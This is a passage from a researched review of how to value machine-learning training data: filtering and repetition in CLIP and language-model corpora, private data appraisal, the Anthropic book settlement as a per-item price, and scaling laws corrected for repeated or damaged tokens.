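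The best bucket had an exponent of −0.18 and the fourth had −0.10. When all the examples are new, doubling the samples seen removes about 12% of the reducible error with the best bucket and 7% with the fourth. The remaining 60% of the pool was not divided into buckets, so −0.10 describes the worst data measured but not the worst data in the pool.

Repetition weakens the exponent. After a model has already seen an example *k* times, the exponent for the next pass is

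b_{k+1} = b·(1/2)^{k/τ}

The half-life τ is the number of passes it takes for the exponent to halve. If τ were 4, the best bucket would have exponents of −0.18, −0.15, −0.13, −0.11 and −0.09 on its first five passes. By the fifth, it would be less useful than the fourth bucket on a first pass, which has an exponent of −0.10. Goyal and colleagues found a crossover at about this point in their own data.

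The error after *k* passes combines the exponents from all of them:

y_k = a·n₁^{b₁} · (n₂/n₁)^{b₂} · … · (n_k/n_{k−1})^{b_k} + d

where *n_j* is the number of samples seen by the end of pass *j*. For a mixture of several equal buckets, the exponent on each pass is the average of the buckets' exponents, and the half-life grows in proportion to the number of buckets. The half-life grows because CLIP learns by comparing each image with the captions of other pairs, and a larger pool supplies many more of these comparisons.

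Adding a worse bucket therefore lowers the average quality of the data immediately, but it also slows the loss of value through repetition. A short training run has little repetition, so the drop in quality matters more and a strict filter is best. In a long training run, the model sees the best examples so often that it learns little more from them, so the buyer does better with a looser filter.

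The table shows which share of the pool the formula favours when the test is ImageNet. The number of passes is the budget divided by the number of pairs kept.

| Budget (samples seen) | Best share of the pool to keep | Passes over the kept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | Top 10% | Up to 8 |
| 100 to 350 million | Top 20% | 4 to 14 |
| 350 to 640 million | Top 30% | 9 to 17 |

A looser filter becomes the best choice at a larger training budget than a comparison of single passes would suggest, because admitting worse data affects the whole run and not just the later passes. Goyal and colleagues predicted the best filter from models trained on separate buckets of data, then checked the predictions by training on combined buckets. As predicted, the best choice was the top 10% of the data at 32 million samples and the top 30% at 640 million.

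A filter's score can rank examples, but how many a developer should keep depends on the budget and probably on the size of the pool. The best tenth of a pool ten times as large would contain ten times as many pairs, so the same budget would repeat them much less. Goyal and colleagues don't know whether their exponents and half-lives would stay the same in a pool 100 times the size. Other researchers have since tested much larger budgets.

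### Appraising data without seeing them

Conditional value is hard to measure before a sale, because the buyer can't train on the new data until the seller hands them over. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate how much a dataset would lower the buyer's test loss, using a method that doesn't require either side to reveal its data.

The estimate uses an influence function, a formula from statistics that predicts how a fitted model would change if it had a few more examples:

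appraisal = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_new

The vector *g_new* is the average gradient of the buyer's model on the seller's examples, and training on them would move the parameters roughly in the opposite direction. *g_test* is the average gradient on the buyer's test examples. If the two vectors point in similar directions, a step that reduces the loss on the new data also reduces the test loss, and the appraisal is positive. The Hessian matrix *H* measures how sharply the loss on the buyer's own training data curves as each parameter changes. Where it curves sharply, those data already constrain the parameter tightly, so new examples will hardly move it. The appraisal therefore depends on the buyer's training data as well as the test examples.

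The procedure has four steps:

1. The buyer trains a model on its own data and computes *g_test* and *H*⁻¹.
2. The buyer encrypts its model and the product of those two quantities, and the seller encrypts the dataset.
3. The two computers jointly calculate *g_new* and the appraisal by secure multi-party computation, a method that lets each side contribute private data without showing them to the other.
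4. Both sides see only the final number, or only whether it exceeds a threshold that the buyer has set.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks. For handwritten digits, they made ten candidate datasets with increasing numbers of 1s and 7s mislabelled as each other. For photographs of planes and cars, the buyer had ten plane photographs for every car photograph but wanted a model for equal numbers of both. The candidates ranged from 5% to 100% planes. For breast cancer, the candidates contained biopsy measurements, a third of which were missing in some tests.

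| Task | Rank correlation between appraisal and quality |
|---|---|
| Digits with wrong labels | 0.96 |
| Planes and cars, all candidates | 0.92 |
| Planes and cars, candidates with at least 55% cars | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer, clean data | 0.88 |
| Breast cancer, missing measurements | 0.81 |

For the digits, quality means few wrong labels, and for the other tasks it means the actual drop in test loss. Every photograph dataset contained 440 pictures, so counting pictures would not have distinguished the best dataset from the worst.

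The weak result for datasets with many cars is serious because a buyer with too many planes is probably looking for those datasets. The method could warn this buyer against buying more planes, but it helped much less in choosing among the promising offers.

The formula averages over the seller's examples, so it rates a dataset's composition but not its size. Xu and colleagues assume that the buyer fixes the number of examples in advance. A buyer comparing datasets of different sizes would also need to consider size.

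All these tests used logistic regression, for which the loss has a single lowest point. Influence functions are less dependable for neural networks. The security also assumes that both sides follow the rules. A dishonest seller could submit better data for appraisal than it later delivers, and a buyer who asked for enough appraisals could in theory reconstruct some of the data.

Fuentes and colleagues offer an alternative for buyers who haven't chosen a model yet. Their system, SecureKL, trains an encrypted classifier to tell the buyer's records from each seller's, as Shen and colleagues did without encryption, and recommends the sellers whose records are hardest to distinguish. Ten of the 12 hospitals improved when they added data from one recommended partner, and all 12 improved with two or three.

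SecureKL's success rate is more impressive than its ranking of partners. The correlation between its score and the gain from a partner was only −0.18, so the score explains about 3% of the variation in gains. Every method tested raised AUC on average, which suggests that most partners help a hospital with so few records. With one partner, matching hospitals by their proportions of men and women gave a larger average gain (0.020) than SecureKL (0.011). With three partners, SecureKL had the higher average gain (0.024 against 0.020) and harmed no hospital, while matching by sex harmed some.

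Sellers sometimes offer a small sample instead. In *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the same kind of similarity score based on 30 records from each seller had a correlation of only −0.08 with the gain, indistinguishable from chance. A sample that small may reveal the data's format and any obvious errors, but it is little help in judging how well the data suit a particular hospital.

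### What a price per item measures

Setting a price per item requires no appraisal. In July 2026, a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between the AI company Anthropic and authors whose books it had used to train its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books (Associated Press, 2026). According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), the judge rejected arguments that the total was too small.

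The payment settles a legal claim about how Anthropic obtained the books. An earlier ruling in the case found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. The $3,000 is therefore not a market price for training data or an estimate of how much a book improved Claude. At a flat rate, a 50,000-word novel brings the same payment as a 200,000-word history, which is four times as much per word.

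It would also be hard to replace the flat rate with a payment based on each book's contribution to the model. One measure of contribution is how much worse the model would be without the book, but adding up these losses can greatly understate the value of the collection. In the pool of six photographs, removing any one lowers the facility location score by only 0.1, because a similar photograph remains. The six losses add up to 0.6, while the whole pool scores 6.0, so paying owners only for these losses would leave 90% of the pool's value unpaid.

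*Data Shapley* avoids this problem by averaging. The six photographs play identical roles, so each would receive 1.0, the same as in an equal split. Paying by count is a reasonable way to share a fixed sum when nobody has good evidence that some contributions mattered more than others. With 482,000 books, gathering that evidence by retraining a large model would be far too expensive.

A seller can also charge by the item without claiming that every item is worth the same. Suppose a2 and b2 each cost 1.0, and a buyer is willing to pay 1.0 for each point of facility location score. A buyer who holds a1 buys only the owl, and one who holds b1 buys only the accordion. Each gains 2.5 points for 1.0. The seller doesn't need to know anything about either buyer, but the buyers can choose well only if they can estimate their own gains before they pay.

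## Do naturally occurring datasets of equal size also differ?

The widest gaps among the ImageNet subsets involved deliberately poor ones, so they leave open whether ordinary datasets of equal size differ much in value. Several groups have since trained models on equal amounts of text from corpora (large text collections) that developers actually use. Models trained on the best and worst of these corpora differ in performance by much more than chance would explain, though many pairs of corpora are too close to tell apart.

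### Twenty-five corpora with equal training

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained language models on 25 corpora. Some were well-known collections, such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb-Edu. The others were the kinds of variants developers often consider, such as Dolma without its computer code, web text with stricter or looser quality filters, and mixtures of two collections in different proportions. For each corpus, the researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million parameters to about a billion, with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models processed 100 billion tokens whichever corpus they used.

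The tests were ten multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, common sense and general knowledge. Viola analysed the published results for the largest models and found that average accuracy was 7.6 percentage points higher with the best corpus than with the worst. Within each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst corpus averaged 12.1 points. This gap is larger because no corpus was always best or always worst, so some of the differences cancel out when accuracy is averaged across benchmarks.

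Results from smaller models suggest that these differences are real. Rankings based on models with 150 million parameters matched the full-size ranking in about 80% of pairs of corpora, using about 2% of the compute of the largest runs. They would have matched in only about half of pairs if corpora were interchangeable at equal token counts. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small models, but none predicted the better corpus more accurately for the same compute.

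On some tests, small models were more useful for identifying the better corpus when they were judged by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of by how often they chose it. On two programming benchmarks, the small models' accuracy was little help in choosing a corpus, but comparing these probabilities identified the better one in about 80% of pairs. Corpora can therefore differ even when accuracy is not yet sensitive enough to show it.

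Small runs are still an imperfect guide to which corpus to buy. According to Viola, the rankings at each of the 13 smaller sizes were correct for at most 89% of pairs of corpora. Choosing the top-ranked corpus led to a final accuracy within one point of the best for only four of those sizes.

### How the gaps compare with training noise

The 7.6-point gap between the best and worst of the 25 corpora is well above what variation between seeds would be expected to produce if all 25 were equally good. Suppose, pessimistically, that the ten-benchmark average varied between runs as much as the noisiest single-benchmark results, with a standard deviation of two points. Averaging three seeds would reduce that to about 1.2 points, and the expected gap would be about 4.5 points. If the noise were independent across benchmarks, the expected gap would be only about 1.4 points.

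Closely ranked corpora are much harder to tell apart. The 25 corpora span 7.6 points, so the average gap between one and the next is about 0.3 points, too small to detect reliably with three runs. A buyer who ignores composition may therefore lose little when choosing between two such corpora, but could lose a lot when choosing between the best and the worst.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied which benchmarks can distinguish these corpora. It defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. If scores range from 40% to 48% and the standard deviation across checkpoints is 0.4 points, the signal is about 20 times the noise.

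The signal-to-noise ratio explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how reliably small models picked the better corpus. Signal or noise alone explained much less. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, scores were steady but close together. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, scores were further apart but noisier, and a single model's accuracy varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. A study that finds no difference between two corpora may therefore have used a benchmark that could not detect one.

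Heineman and colleagues trained another 20 models with a billion parameters, changing only the starting parameters in ten and only the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmark scores that varied more between these runs also varied more between checkpoints. A developer who can do only one run per corpus can therefore roughly estimate the noise from its checkpoints.

### Filtering the same web in different ways

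*DataDecide* took its best-known filtered corpus, DCLM-Baseline, from an earlier benchmark. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, began with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and reduced them to 3.8 trillion, or about 1.6%. There were four steps:

1. Extract the readable text from each page.
2. Apply the rules of an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, to remove spam and other unsuitable pages.
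3. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
4. Score each remaining document with a simple text classifier and keep the top 10%.

The classifier was trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of desirable text, drawn from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were random web documents.

Li and colleagues compared ready-made corpora by training 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens from each. They scored the models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. C4 scored 34.2, Dolma 35.0, RedPajama (another open collection) 35.3 and RefinedWeb 36.9. Dolma produced a worse model than RefinedWeb even though it has five times as many tokens (about 3 trillion versus about 600 billion). But neither run used its whole corpus, so most of Dolma's extra text went unused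 and the experiment in effect compared equal-sized samples.

The choice of filter made a larger difference, more than six points. Li and colleagues trained several versions of the classifier with different examples of desirable text, then used each version to select the top 10% of documents from the same source. The resulting model scored 41.0 when the examples were instructions and forum explanations, 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia, and 34.7 when they came from OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages. Someone who had tried only Wikipedia might have concluded that filtering helps little.

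Looser filtering with the best classifier lowered the score. Keeping 15% of the documents gave 39.8 and keeping 20% gave 38.7, so doubling the dataset from 10% to 20% of the documents lowered the score by more than two points when the number of tokens seen stayed the same. But stricter selection doesn't always help. In tests with smaller models, removing documents with similar meanings, or keeping only pages that many others link to, gave slightly worse results than no further filtering.

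Li and colleagues also compared DCLM-Baseline with FineWeb-Edu, which is itself a filtered corpus of educational web pages.

| Corpus | Tokens seen | Score on 22 tasks | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

Doubling the number of FineWeb-Edu tokens raised the score on the 22 tasks by 3.2 points, while switching to DCLM-Baseline without adding tokens raised it by 5.4. On MMLU, an exam-style test, the gains were similar, with 12 points from doubling the tokens and 11 from switching corpus.

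The scores in the table aren't directly comparable with those for C4 and the other ready-made corpora. An earlier set made with the same classifier and 10% threshold as DCLM-Baseline scored 41.0 after 138 billion tokens, about three points below DCLM-Baseline's score in the table. The earlier set used a different method of removing duplicates, but that choice had almost no effect in a separate test, so something else about the training probably changed as well.

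Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently study variation between runs. The 0.3-point difference between Dolma and RedPajama could easily be chance. The 5.4-point gap between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline is harder to dismiss as chance, particularly because it grew to 7.0 points when the training run doubled in length.

Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the lead. After Li and colleagues removed detectable overlaps with MMLU and HellaSwag, accuracy rose slightly on both. The classifier may still favour text that resembles the tests, since its examples were mostly answers and explanations. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline were less competitive on mathematics and programming, so a buyer interested in those subjects might rank the corpora differently.

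Mixing in text from other sources also changes the result, and whether it helps depends on the data it replaces. Replacing a third of the training text with books, Wikipedia, scientific papers, code and questions from online forums raised the score by 2.2 points for C4 and 1.4 for RefinedWeb, which are ordinary web data. It lowered the score by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline, which is well filtered.

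### The objection to matching on size

When they designed *DataComp*, Gadre and colleagues rejected matching datasets on size, because deciding how much to keep is part of a filter's job.

Suppose a developer has a pool of 100 billion tokens, enough compute to process 20 billion, and a filter that keeps the best 10 billion. A size-matched experiment would compare the filtered text with a random 10 billion tokens, training on each set twice. But the developer would have no reason to repeat random tokens when the same compute could cover 20 billion different ones. The filter is therefore useful only if training twice on the filtered text works better than training once on 20 billion random tokens.

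*DataComp* gives every participant the same pool of up to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs and the same compute, and lets them choose the size of their training set. The best of the initial datasets produced a CLIP model that classified 79.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels. That was 3.7 percentage points more than OpenAI's original CLIP, which used the same training procedure and compute.

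The objection matters most to a developer who owns a pool of data and can choose how much of it to use. A buyer choosing between two finished datasets has no larger pool to draw from, so for that buyer equal size is a fair comparison. Comparing datasets of equal size is also a valid way to test whether size measures training-data value, even if a sensible developer would have used neither dataset.

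The result of a fair comparison also depends on the size of the pool from which the data is selected. At every scale, *DataComp-LM* provides about 57 pool tokens for each training token. A participant can therefore discard 98% of the text without having to repeat any in training, which helps strict filters. Languages with less text online don't have this surplus.

### Filtering Portuguese text

Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Curió-Edu 7B*, ran a comparison much like the example of the 100-billion-token pool. They continued training LLaMA-2, a mainly English model with 7 billion parameters, on Portuguese web text. A filter for educational and scientific documents kept about 10 billion tokens, and they trained the model on these twice. They compared the result with one pass over 20 billion randomly chosen tokens and one pass over 100 billion unfiltered tokens. They also ran the experiment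 with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over more than 40 Portuguese tasks.

| Training text | Distinct tokens | Tokens seen | 7B model | 1.1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20 billion | 20 billion | 32.9 | 13.0 |
| Unfiltered corpus | 100 billion | 100 billion | 34.6 | 14.4 |
| Educational filter | 10 billion | 20 billion | 37.6 | 13.7 |

When trained on the same total number of tokens, the larger model scored 4.7 points higher with the filtered text than with the unfiltered text, even though the filtered text had half as many distinct tokens. Using five times as much unfiltered text, with five times the compute, raised the score by only 1.7 points. Filtering improved scores in all ten task categories, including ethics, programming and school exams. The filtered model also outscored the model trained on all 100 billion tokens in every category, though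 by less than 0.2 points in two.

*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a later paper on Portuguese models, describes the result as 10 billion filtered tokens outperforming 100 billion unfiltered ones. Those figures count distinct tokens. Counting repeats, the filtered model trained on 20 billion tokens and the unfiltered model on 100 billion, so the filtered model used a fifth of the compute, not a tenth.

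The smaller model gained much less from filtering, which raised its score by only 0.7 points for the same number of tokens seen in training. Scores rose in five categories and fell in the other five. Training on the full unfiltered corpus raised the overall score by another 0.7 points. The 10 billion filtered tokens were therefore the better choice for the larger model, while the 100 billion unfiltered tokens were slightly better for the smaller one, given enough compute to use them.

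Almeida and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to benefit from more selective data. That may be right, but the unfiltered 1.1-billion-parameter model also started from a different English model, TinyLlama. It scored below chance on exam questions, so some of the differences between categories may be mostly noise. Each setting has only one score, with no estimate of how much it would vary with another seed. The paper's text also gives the larger filtered model's final score as 36.3, which would reduce its lead over the model trained on the full corpus from three points to about two.

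### A thousand reasoning examples

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, because the model has already learned from a great deal of text. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two existing models could solve, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long reasoning, to produce a dataset of 1,000 examples called s1K.

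"s1: Simple test-time scaling" fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on s1K, on other sets of 1,000 examples, and on the whole pool. It tested each version on AIME 2024 (30 competition math problems), MATH500 (500 competition math problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 advanced science questions).

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
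| Spread evenly over subjects | 1,000 | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| s1K | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

On AIME, training on s1K gave a score 23 points, or seven problems, higher than training on the set spread evenly over subjects. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 40 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is very uncertain. On the other two tests, the intervals for the same comparison include zero.

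The model trained on the whole pool solved only one more AIME problem than the model trained on s1K, and its training took 394 GPU hours instead of 7. This is a strong reason to use s1K if compute is scarce. It is weaker evidence that the other 58,000 examples add nothing, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the whole pool. These intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they leave out variation between training runs.

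Equal numbers of examples can also contain very different amounts of text. The selection of s1K favoured long reasoning, so training on it probably involved more tokens than training on 1,000 random examples. Length can't be the whole explanation, however, because training on the 1,000 longest examples gave a better result than s1K on GPQA Diamond (59.6%) but worse results on the other two tests.

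Muennighoff and colleagues think so few examples are enough because the model learned to reason during its original training, and fine-tuning only activates the ability. If so, s1K is valuable to someone with a capable model but might do very little for anyone else.

Sky-T1 and Bespoke, two datasets released by other groups, can be compared without deliberately searching for good and bad subsets. Each group fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 reasoning examples. Muennighoff and colleagues list MATH500 scores of 82.4% for Sky-T1 and 93.0% for Bespoke. With 500 test problems, the choice of problems is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although the two groups may have trained their models differently.

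### More reasoning data still helps

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared 62 sources of questions on programming, mathematics and science. They took 31,600 questions from each source, had one model write all the answers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on each resulting set. Among the mathematics sources, average scores on mathematics tests ranged from 58.8 for the best source to 38.6 for the one ranked last. The standard error of each score was about one point, so the gap is far larger than the measured noise.

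Those sets all had the same number of examples, but some included repeats. When a source had fewer than 31,600 questions, Guha and colleagues repeated them to reach that number. Some of the weaker sources might therefore have done worse because of repetition as well as poor questions.

Size still mattered a great deal. The first OpenThoughts dataset expanded Bespoke's 17,000 examples to 114,000, mainly by taking more questions from the same sources. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition rose from 12.7% to 25.3%, mostly because of the increase in size. The third version was only slightly larger than the second (1.2 million examples against 1 million), but it had better sources and a different model writing the answers. Accuracy rose from 38.7% to 53.3%, mostly because of these changes in composition.

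*Z1* (2025) describes a cleaner test of size, using random subsets of one collection of reasoning examples. The average score was 48.5 with 16,000 examples, 50.1 with 64,000 and 53.1 with all 107,000. The average length of the examples was almost identical in the three sets, so longer examples can't explain the gains.

The same pattern appears in data for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 sources of tasks, using 10,000 examples from each. On 100 problems that involve fixing faults in real software, the success rate ranged from 32% for the best source to zero for the source ranked last overall. The standard error for the best source was less than two points.

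The ranking of the sources depended on the test. The best source for fixing software, a collection of artificial programming faults, led to a 6% success rate on separate command-line terminal tasks. Questions from a computer help forum led to a higher rate on the terminal tasks (11%) but a lower rate than the best source on fixing software (13%).

Raoof and colleagues then built a dataset of 100,000 examples and used it to fine-tune a model with 32 billion parameters. The model averaged 44.8% over seven benchmarks. Another group had fine-tuned the same starting model on 264,000 examples, and theirs averaged 40.9%. The smaller dataset gave better results overall, but those results had kept improving as the dataset grew. In the largest runs, repeating tasks from the few best sources brought diminishing returns, so Raoof and colleagues added more sources. A source that isn't worth including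 in a set of 10,000 examples may therefore be useful in a set of 100,000.

### What would settle the question

These experiments show that ordinary datasets of equal size can differ substantially, but they don't show how often a buyer would encounter such a difference. The 25 corpora in *DataDecide* are not a random sample of the datasets for sale. Most are variants of a few collections and could be unusually similar for that reason, although the very strict filters used for several could have the opposite effect. The 95 sources of agent tasks are more varied, but they include some that few people would choose for these tests.

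A better experiment would start with several dozen datasets from independent sellers or archives, chosen without regard to their quality. The experimenters would choose the tests in advance and draw random samples from each dataset, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 billion distinct tokens. They would train on every sample with the same compute, using several seeds and a suitable learning rate for each. Repeating this with larger models and more compute would show whether the answer changes with scale.

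The experimenters could then take random pairs of datasets and calculate how often the larger one produced the better model. If datasets with twice as many tokens did so 95% of the time, buyers could reasonably rely on token counts except when choosing between datasets of similar size. If even datasets with eight times as many tokens often didn't, buyers would need to measure composition before looking at size.

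## Can scaling laws be corrected for quality and repetition?

A developer could account for differences in value between equal-sized corpora by replacing the token count in a scaling law with a count of effective tokens. This is the number of fresh tokens of a reference quality that would give the same loss as the actual dataset. If 100 billion tokens of poor text lower the loss as much as 60 billion tokens of good text, the developer enters 60 billion in the basic formula. This method works only if each dataset has a single effective token count that developers can estimate before training and that stays the same across models and tests. Several proposed laws with such corrections predict loss well in the settings they were fitted to, but the size of the correction varies between settings.

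### Discounting repeated tokens

Repetition should be easier to correct for than quality, because a developer knows exactly how often a training run repeats its data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of epochs. They then fitted a formula in which each repeat of a dataset is worth a little less than the one before:

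D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and *D′* is the number of effective tokens, which replaces *D* in the basic law. The fitted constant *R*\*, about 15.4, sets how quickly repeats lose value. The table applies the formula to 100 billion distinct tokens.

| Epochs | Tokens seen | Effective tokens | Average worth of a repeated token |
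|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | – |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.64 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.36 |

The total never exceeds 1.64 trillion tokens, however many epochs the developer adds. The mild discount for a few epochs matches a direct test on models with 8.7 billion parameters. A model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

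In this formula, a repeat can be worthless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some runs that repeated data many times, and their formula badly underestimated the loss for models trained for 44 epochs. They left this effect out because they expected regularisation (methods that discourage a model from memorising) to prevent it.

### When repeats do harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every token seen as if it were fresh and add a separate penalty for overfitting, which means fitting the training text so closely that predictions on new text get worse. In its simplest form, their law is

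L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

where *P* is a fitted constant. For a given number of repeats, doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, and doubling the distinct tokens halves it. On a filtered web corpus, laws of this kind explained 95% to 99% of the variation in loss among runs of several epochs, while effective-token laws explained about 63%.

Lovelace and colleagues also used each law to choose a model size and number of epochs for 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, then trained the resulting models. The effective-token law gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs. The most detailed version of their own law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, and this model did better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7 compared with 19.3.

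The older effective-token law looks somewhat better after its constants for fresh data are refitted. The original constants came from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments and fit the newer single-epoch runs poorly. Refitting them raised the share of variation that the law explained in its own data from 79% to 93%.

The harm from repetition also depends on the training settings. Strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero throughout training, cut *P* by about 70%, though it raised the loss in single-epoch runs.

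*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated tokens directly, by finding how many fresh tokens gave the same loss as each repeated run. The models had up to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs with 300. The 2023 formula predicts about 25 epochs for every model.

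About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same data. In those runs, the repeated dataset was worth fewer effective tokens than the number of distinct tokens it contained, which is impossible under the 2023 formula. Like Lovelace and colleagues, they got a better fit by adding a penalty that depends on *R·N/U* (repeats times parameters, divided by distinct tokens). By their fit, repeating 600 million tokens three times adds about 0.031 bits per byte to the loss of a model with 300 million parameters. With 6 billion distinct tokens, three repeats add only 0.003.

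The best number of epochs can therefore vary greatly between models. In another experiment with a fixed set of distinct tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds the same trend in code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, and suggests choosing the number of repeats with a small model that has the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the larger one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) warns that the best number of repeats for a small model may not suit a larger one. A seller would therefore need to know about the buyer's model before stating how many effective tokens a dataset would provide over ten epochs.

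Some researchers have given up the single quantity. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, use two counts, the examples seen (*T*) and the distinct examples (*D*):

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

The three terms represent too small a model, too little training and overfitting. As *h* grows, the loss rises from its minimum towards that of a model that has learned nothing. This law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests of predicting runs with more compute or more data than those used for fitting. However, Bryant and Liu say that each set of constants holds only for one type of model, one data source and one training method. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) takes a related approach, with separate regimes in which compute, data or model size limits performance.

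### Repeating a tenth of the text

Counting distinct tokens and tokens seen is still not enough when a corpus repeats some documents much more than others. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web text. In each run, 90% of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents, each appearing the same number of times. A pool repeated 10 times contained 1% as many tokens as the whole run, and one repeated 1,000 times contained 0.01%.

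The loss was highest somewhere between repeating many documents a few times and repeating a few documents many times. At its worst, repetition raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2%, depending on the model and the length of training. For the largest model, trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, the pool of repeated documents that raised the loss most contained about 4.5 million tokens, each of which appeared about 155 times.

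That model did only as well as one trained without repetition on 67% of the compute. The comparison is with a smaller model trained on less text, so it doesn't mean a third of the tokens were wasted. But leaving out the repeated documents would have saved only 10% of the compute, so the repeats probably harmed the model. The 67% figure is uncertain because it depends on a curve fitted to six runs.

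The token counts barely differ between these runs. Every run of the largest model processed 6.9 billion tokens. Repeating the pool 10 times left 6.26 billion distinct tokens, and repeating it 1,000 times left 6.19 billion, about 1% fewer. As the pool shrank, the number of distinct tokens fell steadily, but the loss rose and then fell again. A scaling law in which more distinct tokens always mean a lower loss cannot reproduce that pattern.

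Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so the cause is probably not specific to language models. A model can memorise a tiny pool without much effect on what else it learns, and a large pool repeated a few times is almost like fresh data. The harm is greatest when the pool is repeated often enough to distort what the model learns but is too large to memorise easily.

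The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that finishing all the repeats of one part of a dataset before starting the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats over the training run.

### A factor for quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality factor *Q* to the basic law:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ) + E

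*Q* is 1 for clean data and lower for worse data, and γ determines how much quality matters. To vary *Q*, the researchers damaged a chosen share of the training examples and defined *Q* as the share left intact. For language modelling, they took texts from C4 and replaced half the tokens in each damaged text with random ones. For English-to-German translation, they blanked out half the tokens in each damaged sentence pair. They trained on three amounts of data at seven values of *Q* from 1 to 0.5, and repeated every combination three times.

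The fitted exponents were β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401 for language modelling, and β = 0.250 and γ = 0.173 for translation. To convert these into effective tokens, one finds the amount of clean data that gives the same loss:

D_eff = D·Q^(γ/β)

If half the texts are damaged, a language-modelling dataset is worth about 50% of its token count, as if the damaged texts contributed nothing. A translation dataset is worth about 62%. In language modelling, γ/β is almost exactly 1, so effective data and quality shrink together. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from the low values of γ that effective data shrink more slowly than quality, but this is true only for translation.

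We can also use their published losses to check whether the correction is the same for small and large datasets. The table shows how much the language-modelling loss rose when half the texts were damaged.

| Training tokens | Measured rise in loss | Rise according to the fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.298 | 0.310 |
| 1 billion | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| 10 billion | 0.087 | 0.050 |

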